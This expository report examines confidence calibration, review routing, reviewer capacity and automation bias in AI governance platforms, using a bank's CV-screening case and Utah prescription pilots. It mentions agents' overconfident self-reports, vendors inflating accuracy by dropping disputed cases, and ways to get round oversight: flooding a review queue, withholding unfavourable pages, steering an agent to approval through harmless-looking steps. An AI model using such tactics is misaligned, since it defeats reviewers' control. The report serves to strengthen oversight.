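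The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the verdicts in the table score 0.132. ffrench-Constant and colleagues prefer it because a model gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to its verdict being correct. But accuracy also affects the score, so a low Brier score does not by itself prove good calibration.

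Calibration is different from the ability to rank correct verdicts above wrong ones. In the table, 820 of the 1,000 verdicts are correct. If the platform gave every verdict a confidence of 0.82, its ECE would be zero, but the score would be useless for deciding which verdicts to check. A platform that gave every correct verdict 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98 would be badly calibrated, but its scores would separate the two perfectly.

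The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for random scores, 1 for a perfect ranking, and about 0.72 in the table. A risk department that can review 20 cases a week needs a good ranking so that it reviews the worst cases first. It needs calibration to know how many errors remain among the cases it doesn't review, which matters for setting a review threshold.

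Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Once the auditor has the table, the platform can display 0.90 instead of 0.95 and 0.50 instead of 0.70. This correction cannot improve a ranking that is no better than chance. It also holds only for the model, prompt and mix of cases that produced the data, so the auditor needs to check it again after a new model release.

Finding out which verdicts were correct is harder. The bank may learn only after a year of hiring whether it should have approved the CV-screening tool, and if it rejects a tool, it may never learn. The bank also needs many verdicts at each score. If 86 of 100 past verdicts with a confidence of 0.86 were right, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere between 78% and 92%. With a few hundred approval verdicts a year spread across many scores, collecting enough at each one would take years. The bank could instead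 test the platform on old cases with known outcomes, or ask the vendor for results from many customers.

The reference answers can themselves be wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) rechecked *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions for AI models, and corrected faulty items. GPT-5.2's measured accuracy rose from 33% on the original version to 43% on the corrected one, which reduced its calibration error from 45 percentage points to 36. Part of its apparent overconfidence therefore came from errors in the exam. The problem is likely to be worse for governance verdicts, where two experts may disagree about whether a tool is acceptable.

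### How well calibrated recent models are

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models, all since superseded, 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that.

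Newer models were not always better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models in the test, came last with a score of 0.367. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%. GPT-5 at its standard setting scored 0.117. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5 but tended to be underconfident, which is usually safer than being overconfident. A bank can't infer a model's calibration from its accuracy, so it has to measure calibration separately.

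A multiple-choice question is also much simpler than a governance case. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) argues that calibration methods for single answers do not carry over to agents, because errors accumulate from step to step and external tools add uncertainty. If each of ten steps is 98% likely to be right and any mistake spoils the result, the verdict is only 82% likely to be right. An agent that gave its confidence in the last step as its confidence in the verdict would be far too confident. Zhang and colleagues instead train a small model to predict success using signals from all of the agent's steps.

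*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that the confidence at each step should estimate whether the whole task will succeed, because a long task usually has many acceptable routes and it is often unclear whether a single step is "correct". In the paper's experiments, the software enters 0.5 if the agent gives no number or gives it in the wrong format. This is sensible in a research project, but in the bank's log, a 0.5 that means "no answer" would look the same as a 0.5 that expresses real doubt.

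Studies of agents mostly find overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to predict their own success and found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than standard reviews made afterwards, even though the agent had less information, but the differences were not always significant. A score that the verdict agent produces after writing its report may therefore not be better than one it produces beforehand.

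*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of prompting agents for their confidence. All three produced scores well above the actual success rates. The scores were still useful for ranking, but the study concludes that they need recalibration before anyone reads them as probabilities.

The evidence on whether more reasoning improves calibration is mixed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5 was better calibrated at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested agents on long, specialised tasks and found that the reasoning setting had virtually no effect on calibration. Smaller models did worse in both studies. The second study's tasks are closer to the bank's, so a higher reasoning setting may not fix the bank's scores. That study also found that repeated runs often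 differed in whether the agent finished, and that a reliable comparison took about five runs per configuration.

### Eight configurations of one model

An organisation that buys a governance platform rarely chooses how the platform words its prompts or extracts scores. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) measured how much such choices matter. She had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions that members of parliament asked the British prime minister between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with human coders' labels. She tested eight configurations, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples, asked for reasoning before the answer, or mentioned the historical period.

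The configurations had similar accuracy, matching the human label in 68.2% to 70.3% of cases, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the configuration. On one question, about a women's refuge in financial trouble, five configurations chose "law and crime", as the human coders had, and three chose "social welfare". If the bank's platform behaved in the same way, the verdict in about one case in four would depend on which prompt an engineer chose, and the accuracy figures would not show this.

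Labels varied even when the settings stayed the same. Yorke ran the default configuration five times, and pairs of runs disagreed on 2.78% of the labels on average. Across those runs, 65 questions changed label at least once.

Her results also suggest that agreement can be a poor measure of confidence. All eight configurations gave the same label to 908 questions, so a platform that used agreement as its score would have given these a confidence of 1. But the shared label matched the human one on only 79.0% of them and differed on the other 191. The human coders may have been wrong on some of the 191, as many questions touch on several topics. Still, the eight configurations all used the same model, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

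The same figure shows how a vendor could raise its reported accuracy without improving its product. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all configurations agreed, the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. The filter also removed half of the questions about public lands. A buyer who sees an accuracy figure should ask which cases the vendor left out.

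Yorke then applied a simple review rule to every configuration and flagged any label with a score below 0.99. The share of flagged labels ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Two of the configurations illustrate the difference:

| Configuration | Flagged for review | Accuracy of all labels | Accuracy of labels not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, label only | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

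The rule was useful with the default setting, since the labels it let through were clearly better than average. When step-by-step reasoning was on, the rule filtered out almost nothing, because nearly every score was close to 1, even for labels that contradicted the human coders. An organisation could switch on reasoning, see its review queue almost disappear, and conclude that the system had become more reliable.

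The score was a token probability, which Yorke warns was not calibrated. When the model reasoned first, the software may have read that probability before the final answer. The range from 0.9% to 41.0% therefore measures the whole procedure, including this possible fault, and does not establish that reasoning makes a model overconfident. A real platform could contain the same fault, so an auditor has reason to examine how it extracts its scores.

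GPT-4o is an old model, and Yorke tested it on a single task, so the percentages probably don't apply to a current verdict agent. She ran the repeats about five months after the main experiment, using a model name that doesn't specify a version, so some of the differences between configurations may come from changes to the model. The main experiment had 17 configurations, but the raw outputs were lost when a cloud environment was deleted, and usable labels and scores survived for only eight.

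Yorke also examined 37 UK and EU documents to find out whether official requirements cover these problems. They all bear on AI in public services, and they include the AI Act. Both sets of documents expect testing and human oversight, but they leave much of the detail to the organisations involved:

- **Repeated runs:** The AI Act requires consistent performance from high-risk systems but does not name a statistic for agreement between runs. A guide by several national audit offices, including the UK's, recommends running the same prompt several times. It does not set a common measure or prescribe what to do about each disagreement.
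- **Pass marks:** Under the AI Act, the provider tests a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and largely chooses them itself. UK guidance leaves the choice to public bodies. One framework offers an example, that reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable.
- **Shared errors and excluded cases:** The relevant passages do not consistently ask organisations to report errors that all configurations share. They do not specifically address the effect of dropping disputed cases.
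- **Review by score:** UK guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to trained reviewers, and one framework recommends testing the triggers for a handover. How a platform extracts the score and applies it to a particular task still needs separate examination.

Yorke coded the documents alone with the help of AI tools, and does not report that a second coder reviewed her work. She also points out that broader duties in the same documents may still require some of these checks, so an organisation can't treat the gaps as permission to skip the checks.

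She suggests that organisations keep a short assurance record. It would list the model version and configuration, the cases the test excluded, how many individual labels changed between runs and configurations, the errors that all configurations shared, and the review rule and the person responsible for it. Nobody has yet tested whether such a record improves scrutiny, but most of it would take the bank little extra work, because its platform already runs the verdict agent 50 times per case.

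## Deciding which verdicts a person reviews

Even with a well-calibrated confidence score, the bank has to decide which verdicts take effect automatically and which go to a person, a decision called routing. The simplest routing rule is a single cut-off, such as "review everything below 0.9", but it doesn't account for how serious an error would be or whether the reviewer is likely to notice it.

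### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the automated verdict is right, q the probability that the verdict is right after a review, L the loss from a wrong verdict and c the cost of the review. The expected loss is (1 − p) × L without a review and (1 − q) × L + c with one. A review therefore pays when

(q − p) × L > c

Suppose p is 0.92, q is 0.95 and a review costs 200 euros in staff time. If an error would cost 100,000 euros, the 3-percentage-point gain in accuracy is worth 3,000 euros on average, so the bank should review the verdict. If an error would cost 1,000 euros, the same gain is worth only 30 euros, so the bank should not review it.

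Review is worthless at any stakes when q − p is zero. If a reviewer confirms whatever the agent proposes, for example, the bank gains no safety by sending her even its most dangerous tools. Low confidence isn't a sufficient reason for review either. If the file lacks the facts that would settle a case, the reviewer may be guessing as much as the agent, and the bank should pay for another test instead.

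The formula also gives a confidence threshold for each level of stakes, since a review pays when p is below q − c/L. With q at 0.95 and c at 200 euros, the thresholds are:

| Loss from an error | Review if p is below |
|---|---|
| 1,000 euros | 0.75 |
| 10,000 euros | 0.93 |
| 100,000 euros | 0.948 |

The threshold never rises above 0.95, however large the loss. Above 0.95, this reviewer would on average make the verdict worse, so the bank would need a better review, such as one by a specialist with more time.

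A single value of L is too simple when wrong approvals and wrong rejections cost different amounts. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 approvals are wrong, and that the reviewer corrects 50 of them but also overturns 20 correct approvals. Accuracy rises from 92% to 95%. If a wrong approval costs 100,000 euros and a wrong rejection costs 5,000, her corrections save 5 million euros and her mistakes lose 100,000.

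Suppose she reviews 1,000 rejections with the same success. Correcting 50 wrong rejections saves the bank 250,000 euros, but wrongly approving 20 bad tools costs it 2 million. The review leaves the bank 1.75 million euros worse off, even though accuracy again rises by 3 points.

The result depends on whose losses the bank counts. When the tool wrongly ranks a good applicant last, she may lose a job, but the bank loses little if it has other good applicants. A bank that counts only its own losses will find that almost no rejection is worth reviewing. The record should therefore include who set L and whose harm it covers.

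### Letting confidence decide who answers

In machine learning, selective prediction means that a model answers when it is confident enough and abstains otherwise. Learning to defer trains the system to either answer or defer to a person, depending on which of them is more likely to be right. Selective prediction uses only p from the formula, while learning to defer also tries to estimate q.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of routing by confidence at Google DeepMind. An AI rater searched the web and judged whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate. It rated each sentence 50 times. The most common rating was its verdict, and agreement between runs was its confidence score, as on the bank's platform. The researchers also had 475 people, recruited online, rate the same sentences without AI help. Each sentence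 received 5.5 human ratings on average, and the researchers used the majority rating.

They then used the human verdict for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Rater | All 1,918 sentences | 280 with low confidence | Other 1,638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92.4% |
| Human majority | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82.2% |
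| Routed | 89.3% | 71.3% | 92.4% |

The whole gain comes from the 280 sentences, on which the human majority was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI. That amounts to about 30 more correct verdicts out of 1,918, or 1.6%, which is the difference between 87.7% and 89.3%.

The raters did about 25 ratings an hour, so 5.5 ratings took roughly 13 minutes. By the formula, sending a sentence to them made sense if preventing a wrong verdict was worth more than about two hours of a rater's time. That is a low threshold for a governance verdict, but a 52-page file takes much longer to review than a sentence.

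Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it was among the thresholds with the highest accuracy on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller. However, a range of thresholds below 0.74 also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone, and the improvement at 0.62 was statistically significant. The raters were not fact-checking specialists, and a risk department's staff could do better or worse on their own cases.

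Routing worked here because the AI's accuracy fell much further than the human raters' on the low-confidence sentences. If people had found the same sentences equally hard, routing would have gained nothing. Routing also needs a score that singles out the doubtful cases, and the score in one of Yorke's configurations barely did.

The bank has to measure q on the cases it actually routes, because people can be less accurate on those cases than overall. The human majority was right on 80.6% of all sentences but only 71.3% of the routed ones. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to test agents before deployment, notes that a more selective policy may send people harder cases, so their accuracy can change with the threshold. It also describes how to compare many thresholds by replaying saved runs, which the bank can do without running the agent again if routing happens only after the agent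 has finished its work.

### A routing table for the bank

The bank could combine risk and confidence as follows, using the thresholds calculated above. The three losses are invented, and reviewers are assumed to be equally accurate at every risk level.

| Risk level | Confidence at or above the threshold | Confidence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low: the tool converts CVs to a common layout (0.75) | Verdict takes effect; occasional random checks | The agent repeats its tests; a reviewer decides if the score stays low |
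| Medium: the tool ranks applicants for a recruiter (0.93) | Verdict takes effect; frequent random checks | One reviewer decides first |
| High: the tool rejects applicants by itself (0.948) | One reviewer decides first | Two reviewers decide separately, after more tests |

The CV-screening tool, with medium risk and confidence 0.86, goes to one reviewer.

The table requires human review for high-risk tools with high confidence, which the formula would approve automatically, because the bank has too few past cases to know whether a score of 0.96 is accurate. If the score is accurate, a review costs about 1,200 euros on average, including the errors the reviewer introduces. If such verdicts are right only 85% of the time, a review saves 9,800 euros. The system that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built similarly lets an organisation keep human review for high-impact actions even when all the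 evidence is in order.

Some cases should go to a person whatever their scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that escalates an agent's action if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if it is irreversible, or if it costs more than the agent may spend alone. Any one of these conditions is enough, so an irreversible action is escalated even when its estimated chance of success is high. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds actions that are novel or reach outside the organisation. A person has to review an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of the applicants' files, before the agent carries it out.

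Missing evidence is another reason to send a verdict to a reviewer, because the confidence score may not account for evidence the agent has not seen. The bank's document agent read 38 of 52 pages, so its case would go to a reviewer even with a score of 0.99. Under Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' rules, ten weak documents cannot replace one required change approval, and removing evidence can never turn a "review" into an "allow". Otherwise, a supplier could get a faster approval by leaving out unfavourable pages.

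Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also ran 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules, on which two human annotators agreed every time. The rule-based systems were more cautious than the annotators, and a language model's answers were closer to theirs. A bank with strict evidence rules should therefore expect its reviewers to spend some time on cases that a person would allow at once.

The platform should also route a case to a person when its agents contradict each other. For example, the testing agent might report that the tool ignores age, while the document agent finds that the tool's inputs include graduation year, which can indicate age. A reviewer can ask the supplier how the tool uses graduation year, whereas a verdict agent could write an explanation that hides the contradiction.

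When an affected person challenges a verdict, a human should always review it, preferably one who has not handled the case before. An applicant may know that the tool misread her employment dates, an error nobody could detect from the score. In a Utah pilot, software from Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions, and patients can request human review at any time, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Signs of suicidality, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy also trigger immediate review by a clinician.

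### Errors the platform is confident about

One objection to confidence-based routing is that the worst errors may be the ones that never look doubtful. The DeepMind figures support this. The AI made about 236 errors, and roughly 125 of them were among the 1,638 sentences not routed to people. Even if raters had judged the other 280 perfectly, overall accuracy would have risen to only 93.5%. Sending people the confident cases too would not have helped, since the human majority was ten points less accurate than the AI on those.

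A better remedy is for the platform to randomly sample cases whose verdicts took effect without review and have a person judge each one from the evidence. This gives the bank an estimate of p for its confident verdicts, which it can't get from reviewing only the doubtful ones.

Suppose the bank checks 300 such verdicts and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. When no errors are found, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 checks with no errors. If the bank's platform erred as often as the DeepMind model did on its confident sentences, a sample of 300 would contain about 23 errors.

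With 20,000 applicants a year, a bound of 1% would still allow 200 wrong rankings. The bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the sample. If only six of the 300 applicants were over 60, finding no errors among them would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 39% for that group, so the bank should draw extra cases from groups it worries about. The bank also has to restart its count of checked cases when a new version of the model is released.

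The checkers also have to be good at finding errors. If they miss four in ten errors, the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.7%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends testing them with constructed cases whose answers are known, or with old cases that someone had ample time to judge. The organisation then compares these answers with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. The bank could add a few invented tools with a planted fault to its reviewers' queue each month.

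Random checks will miss most individual errors. When a check finds an error, the bank has to reopen that case and search for others with the same cause. It should keep complaints and suspicious-looking cases separate from the random sample. Reviewing these finds errors faster, but including them in the sample would distort the estimated error rate.

### Capacity, queues and timeouts

Routing rules often specify a percentage of verdicts to review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a percentage is not a workable policy without the expected number of cases for human review. At the bank, 5% of the 400 approval verdicts a year is 20 cases, while 5% of the 20,000 applicants is 1,000, or about 20 a week. If a prompt change moved the flagged share across the range Yorke found, the number of applicant cases would vary between 180 and 8,200 a year.

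A queue becomes slow well before the reviewers reach full capacity, because cases arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If the risk department can handle 20 cases a week and 10 arrive, a case takes half a working day. If 19 arrive, it takes a week. At 20 or more, the backlog grows without limit. The bank therefore needs spare review capacity, even if its reviewers look underused in quiet weeks.

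Reviewers may also become less reliable as their caseload grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes this effect in its model of routing, in which software escalates an action to a reviewer if the action's risk score reaches a threshold. Each escalation adds to the reviewer's load, so the best threshold depends on how many cases she has already had.

This effect could be strong enough that reviewing more cases prevents fewer errors. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer with 20 cases a week raises their accuracy from 92% to 95%, which prevents 0.6 errors a week. With 60 cases, she has a third of the time for each and raises accuracy only to 92.5%, which prevents 0.3 errors a week.

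For this reason, sending every verdict to a person can make review less effective. In the DeepMind experiment, giving people all 1,918 sentences would have reduced accuracy from 89.3% to 80.6%, even without any fatigue. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a fleet of agents generates more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a reviewer given a long text and little time may approve requests without properly checking them. They also note that an attacker can steer an agent to the approval step through a series of harmless-looking actions. They think a policy should check those earlier actions first, call on a person selectively, and show that person the relevant context.

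When reviewers don't have time for every qualifying case, the bank should start with those where an hour of review prevents the largest expected loss. For example, three one-hour reviews that each prevent an expected loss of 1,200 euros should come before a four-hour review that prevents one of 3,000 euros. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a fixed limit on cases per reviewer, risk tier and period. If the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The bank should avoid lowering the confidence threshold to make the queue fit. If it does lower the threshold, the log should record the change and who made it, because some cases that previously required review will now pass without it.

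The platform also needs a rule for cases that nobody answers. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an escalated action stays suspended until the approver responds. The approver can be a person, an agent with more authority, or an external workflow, so a log entry of "escalated" does not prove that a person saw the case.

Suspending the CV-screening tool while a case awaits review is a safe default, since the bank can keep recruiting by hand. But a case can't wait forever, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that an escalation cannot end in an accountable verdict if nobody owns the decision. For example, the platform could pass the case to a named deputy after two days and close the request as "expired, not reviewed" after five. The platform should never treat a missing response as approval, because anyone could then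 get a tool approved by flooding the queue. If the supplier installs a new release during the wait, the agents should run their tests again before the reviewer decides.

For urgent protective actions, such as freezing a payment card, the agent should act first, and a person should review the action within the hour. The log should label both kinds of timeout so that nobody later mistakes an automatic default for a reviewer's judgement.

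### Loosening review in stages in Utah

A new system has no record from which to estimate p, so an organisation can start by having a person review every verdict, then relax the review as evidence comes in. Utah has approved such a plan for acne treatment, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). Nolla Health's software issues first prescriptions under three stages of physician review.

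The stakes are low by design. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the software can choose only from preapproved treatments, and that the pilot excludes oral medicines and severe acne. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the stages as the company described them:

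| Stage | Patients | Review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation and side effect | Not given |

The accounts differ on the timing of reviews. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in stage two and weekly samples in stage three, and mentions only one physician in stage one.

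To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These conditions are clearer than those in most routing rules, but the early samples are small. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and if none of 500 does, it could be as high as 0.6%. In stage three, the company would have to issue 3,000 prescriptions before the 10% sample reached 300.

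The 95% target is also slightly below the rate of more than 96% at which the company says clinicians agreed with its recommendations before the launch. The agreement rate counts every disagreement equally, whether the physician would have chosen a milder cream or suspected skin cancer. If stage one covers only the prescriptions the software writes, as ABC News' account suggests, it will not reveal patients whom the software wrongly turned away.

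The company cannot loosen the review rules on its own. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) incorporates the company's safety protocol and requires all parties, including the state's licensing division, to sign any change. A bank could similarly require its risk department to approve any change the recruitment department proposes to the routing rule.

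An earlier Utah pilot suggests that the first stage can take longer than scheduled. In the pilot, software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. About three months after the launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, and the state wanted more time before drawing firm conclusions, according to a status update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

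Doctronic also graded each disagreement between its software and the clinicians by medical risk, and none of the reported cases exceeded "minor-to-moderate". These grades let a regulator roughly estimate L as well as p. A bank that relaxed its reviews in the same way would also need a rule for tightening them again, for example when the platform's vendor changes the model or a random check finds a serious error.

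## How reviewers behave when they see an automated verdict

When the reviewer opens the case of the CV-screening tool, the agent has already concluded "approve with conditions". If she sees this verdict first, she may read the file looking for reasons to agree. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and it leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice. The reviewer would make this error if she confirmed the approval even though the test report showed a gap above the bank's limit. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The document agent stopped at page 38 of 52, and if the screen displays no warning, she may never open the other 14 pages.

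People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) therefore focuses on whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, rather than on trust alone. In the 22 experiments it reviews, attempts to improve this ability had mixed results, with seven studies finding a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect, so a bank that redesigns its review screen can't assume that the new one is better.

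### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise that a person keeps discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. The documents rarely cite evidence that people can do what is required of them.

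Green argues that all three approaches fail. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "confirm". Discretion helps only if people use it well, and often they don't. Police in London judged matches from a live face-recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Requiring meaningful involvement also fails, because explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

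These failures occur because organisations adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green considers this harder than making the prediction unaided. But Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

Green's second objection is that a reviewer makes a flawed system look safe and then takes the blame when it fails, although managers and vendors made the important choices. Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. First, the agency must write a report that justifies using an algorithm for the decision at all and gives experimental evidence that the planned human oversight works. Then the public or a democratically accountable body must approve the report before the agency may use the algorithm.

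The bank's approval has the weakness that Green describes. It depends on a recruiter reading every application before any rejection, but the testing agent tested the tool without a recruiter. Under Green's first stage, the bank would have to find out whether recruiters who see the tool's ranking still notice a good applicant near the bottom. That might delay the purchase by some weeks. The second stage is harder to apply to a private bank, which has no equivalent of a city council.

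Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions that nobody can verify at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A governance reviewer is in a better position, because she can open the supplier's document and read page 45. Her situation is closer to that of participants in some of the later experiments, who could check the AI's work.

### The Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment

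The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe three steps in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work performance. They also received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

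Finally, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. The AI graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic. The researchers told participants which type of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each participant's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

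The full report, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, compares the applicants whom the professionals chose with those whom the AI recommended:

| Average result | Generic AI | Fair AI | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums solved, chosen applicant | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Sums solved, recommended applicant | 64.8 | 61.2 | – |
| Repaid on a loan of 100, chosen applicant | 109.8 | 107.2 | 109.1 |
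| Repaid on a loan of 100, recommended applicant | 119.8 | 114.9 | – |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than if they had picked applicants at random, and the AI's advice did not improve their results. They would have earned more by following it. But the AI's advantage may be overstated, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

Participants followed the AI's recommendation only about 55% of the time even when its grades for two applicants were furthest apart, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, and they rated the two as equally fair and accurate despite having been told the difference. Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, so asking reviewers how much they rely on a platform may reveal little about how often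 they follow its verdicts.

The advice still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI, but the two accounts differ on how the generic AI affected it. The conference paper reports that the preference turned into discrimination against women, while the detailed results in the full report describe a smaller bias against men overall, which reversed into a bias against women among male participants. Both accounts report that the generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians and that the fair AI did not remove the existing nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as strongly with either AI as without one.

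Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Yet the generic AI shifted outcomes in the direction of its bias even though people frequently ignored its advice. This was probably because participants departed from the advice for many different reasons, which partly cancelled out, while the AI's bias ran in the same direction in every pair. Frequent disagreement with an AI therefore does not prove that its bias has been contained.

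The 55% figure probably doesn't apply to the bank. The participants had no file to check, and professional experience is little help in using a stranger's age and income to guess how fast they add numbers. Interviews with 13 of the participants are closer to the reviewer's situation. The interviewees put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

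### Which kinds of help mislead people

In the DeepMind experiment on routing, people judged sentences without help. Jain and colleagues then tested what happens when raters see some of the AI's work. They compared one condition without help to nine with different forms of it, with an average of 72 people in each. The results below show how often individual raters were right on the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence.

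| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and labels | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |
| The same, plus its confidence score | 84% | Significantly worse than without help |

The AI gave each sentence a label such as "accurate". Seeing both the label and the AI's reasoning helped raters most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, so there was no significant gain overall. Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw the label with only a confidence score. With the label alone, they did somewhat worse when the AI was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another condition, the AI argued for two opposing answers, which neither helped nor hurt, possibly because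 raters ignored the arguments.

The researchers had warned raters in several places that the AI's output could be misleading, and the confidence scores for these sentences were no higher than 62%. Neither prevented over-reliance, so a bank can't expect "confidence 0.55" on the screen to make a reviewer sceptical.

Only the search results with selected quotations improved reviewers' accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. They raised individual accuracy across all 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Jain and colleagues then collected enough ratings with this form of help to use majority votes. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when sentences were routed to people without help.

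Part of that two-point gain may come from practice, because the round with quotations took place later and earlier participants could join again. In a final round, with raters from the same, now more practised pool, routing to raters who had no help reached 90.3%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with labels and confidence scores made raters significantly worse than no help did.

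The raters also worked more slowly in the final round, averaging 13 ratings an hour compared with 25 in the first, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. Even so, a screen that helps a new reviewer may hinder an experienced one, and the bank would have to repeat its tests as its staff improve.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a different form of help, showing people the two answers GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation. The questions covered science, factual claims, long documents and attempts at deception. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, this raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

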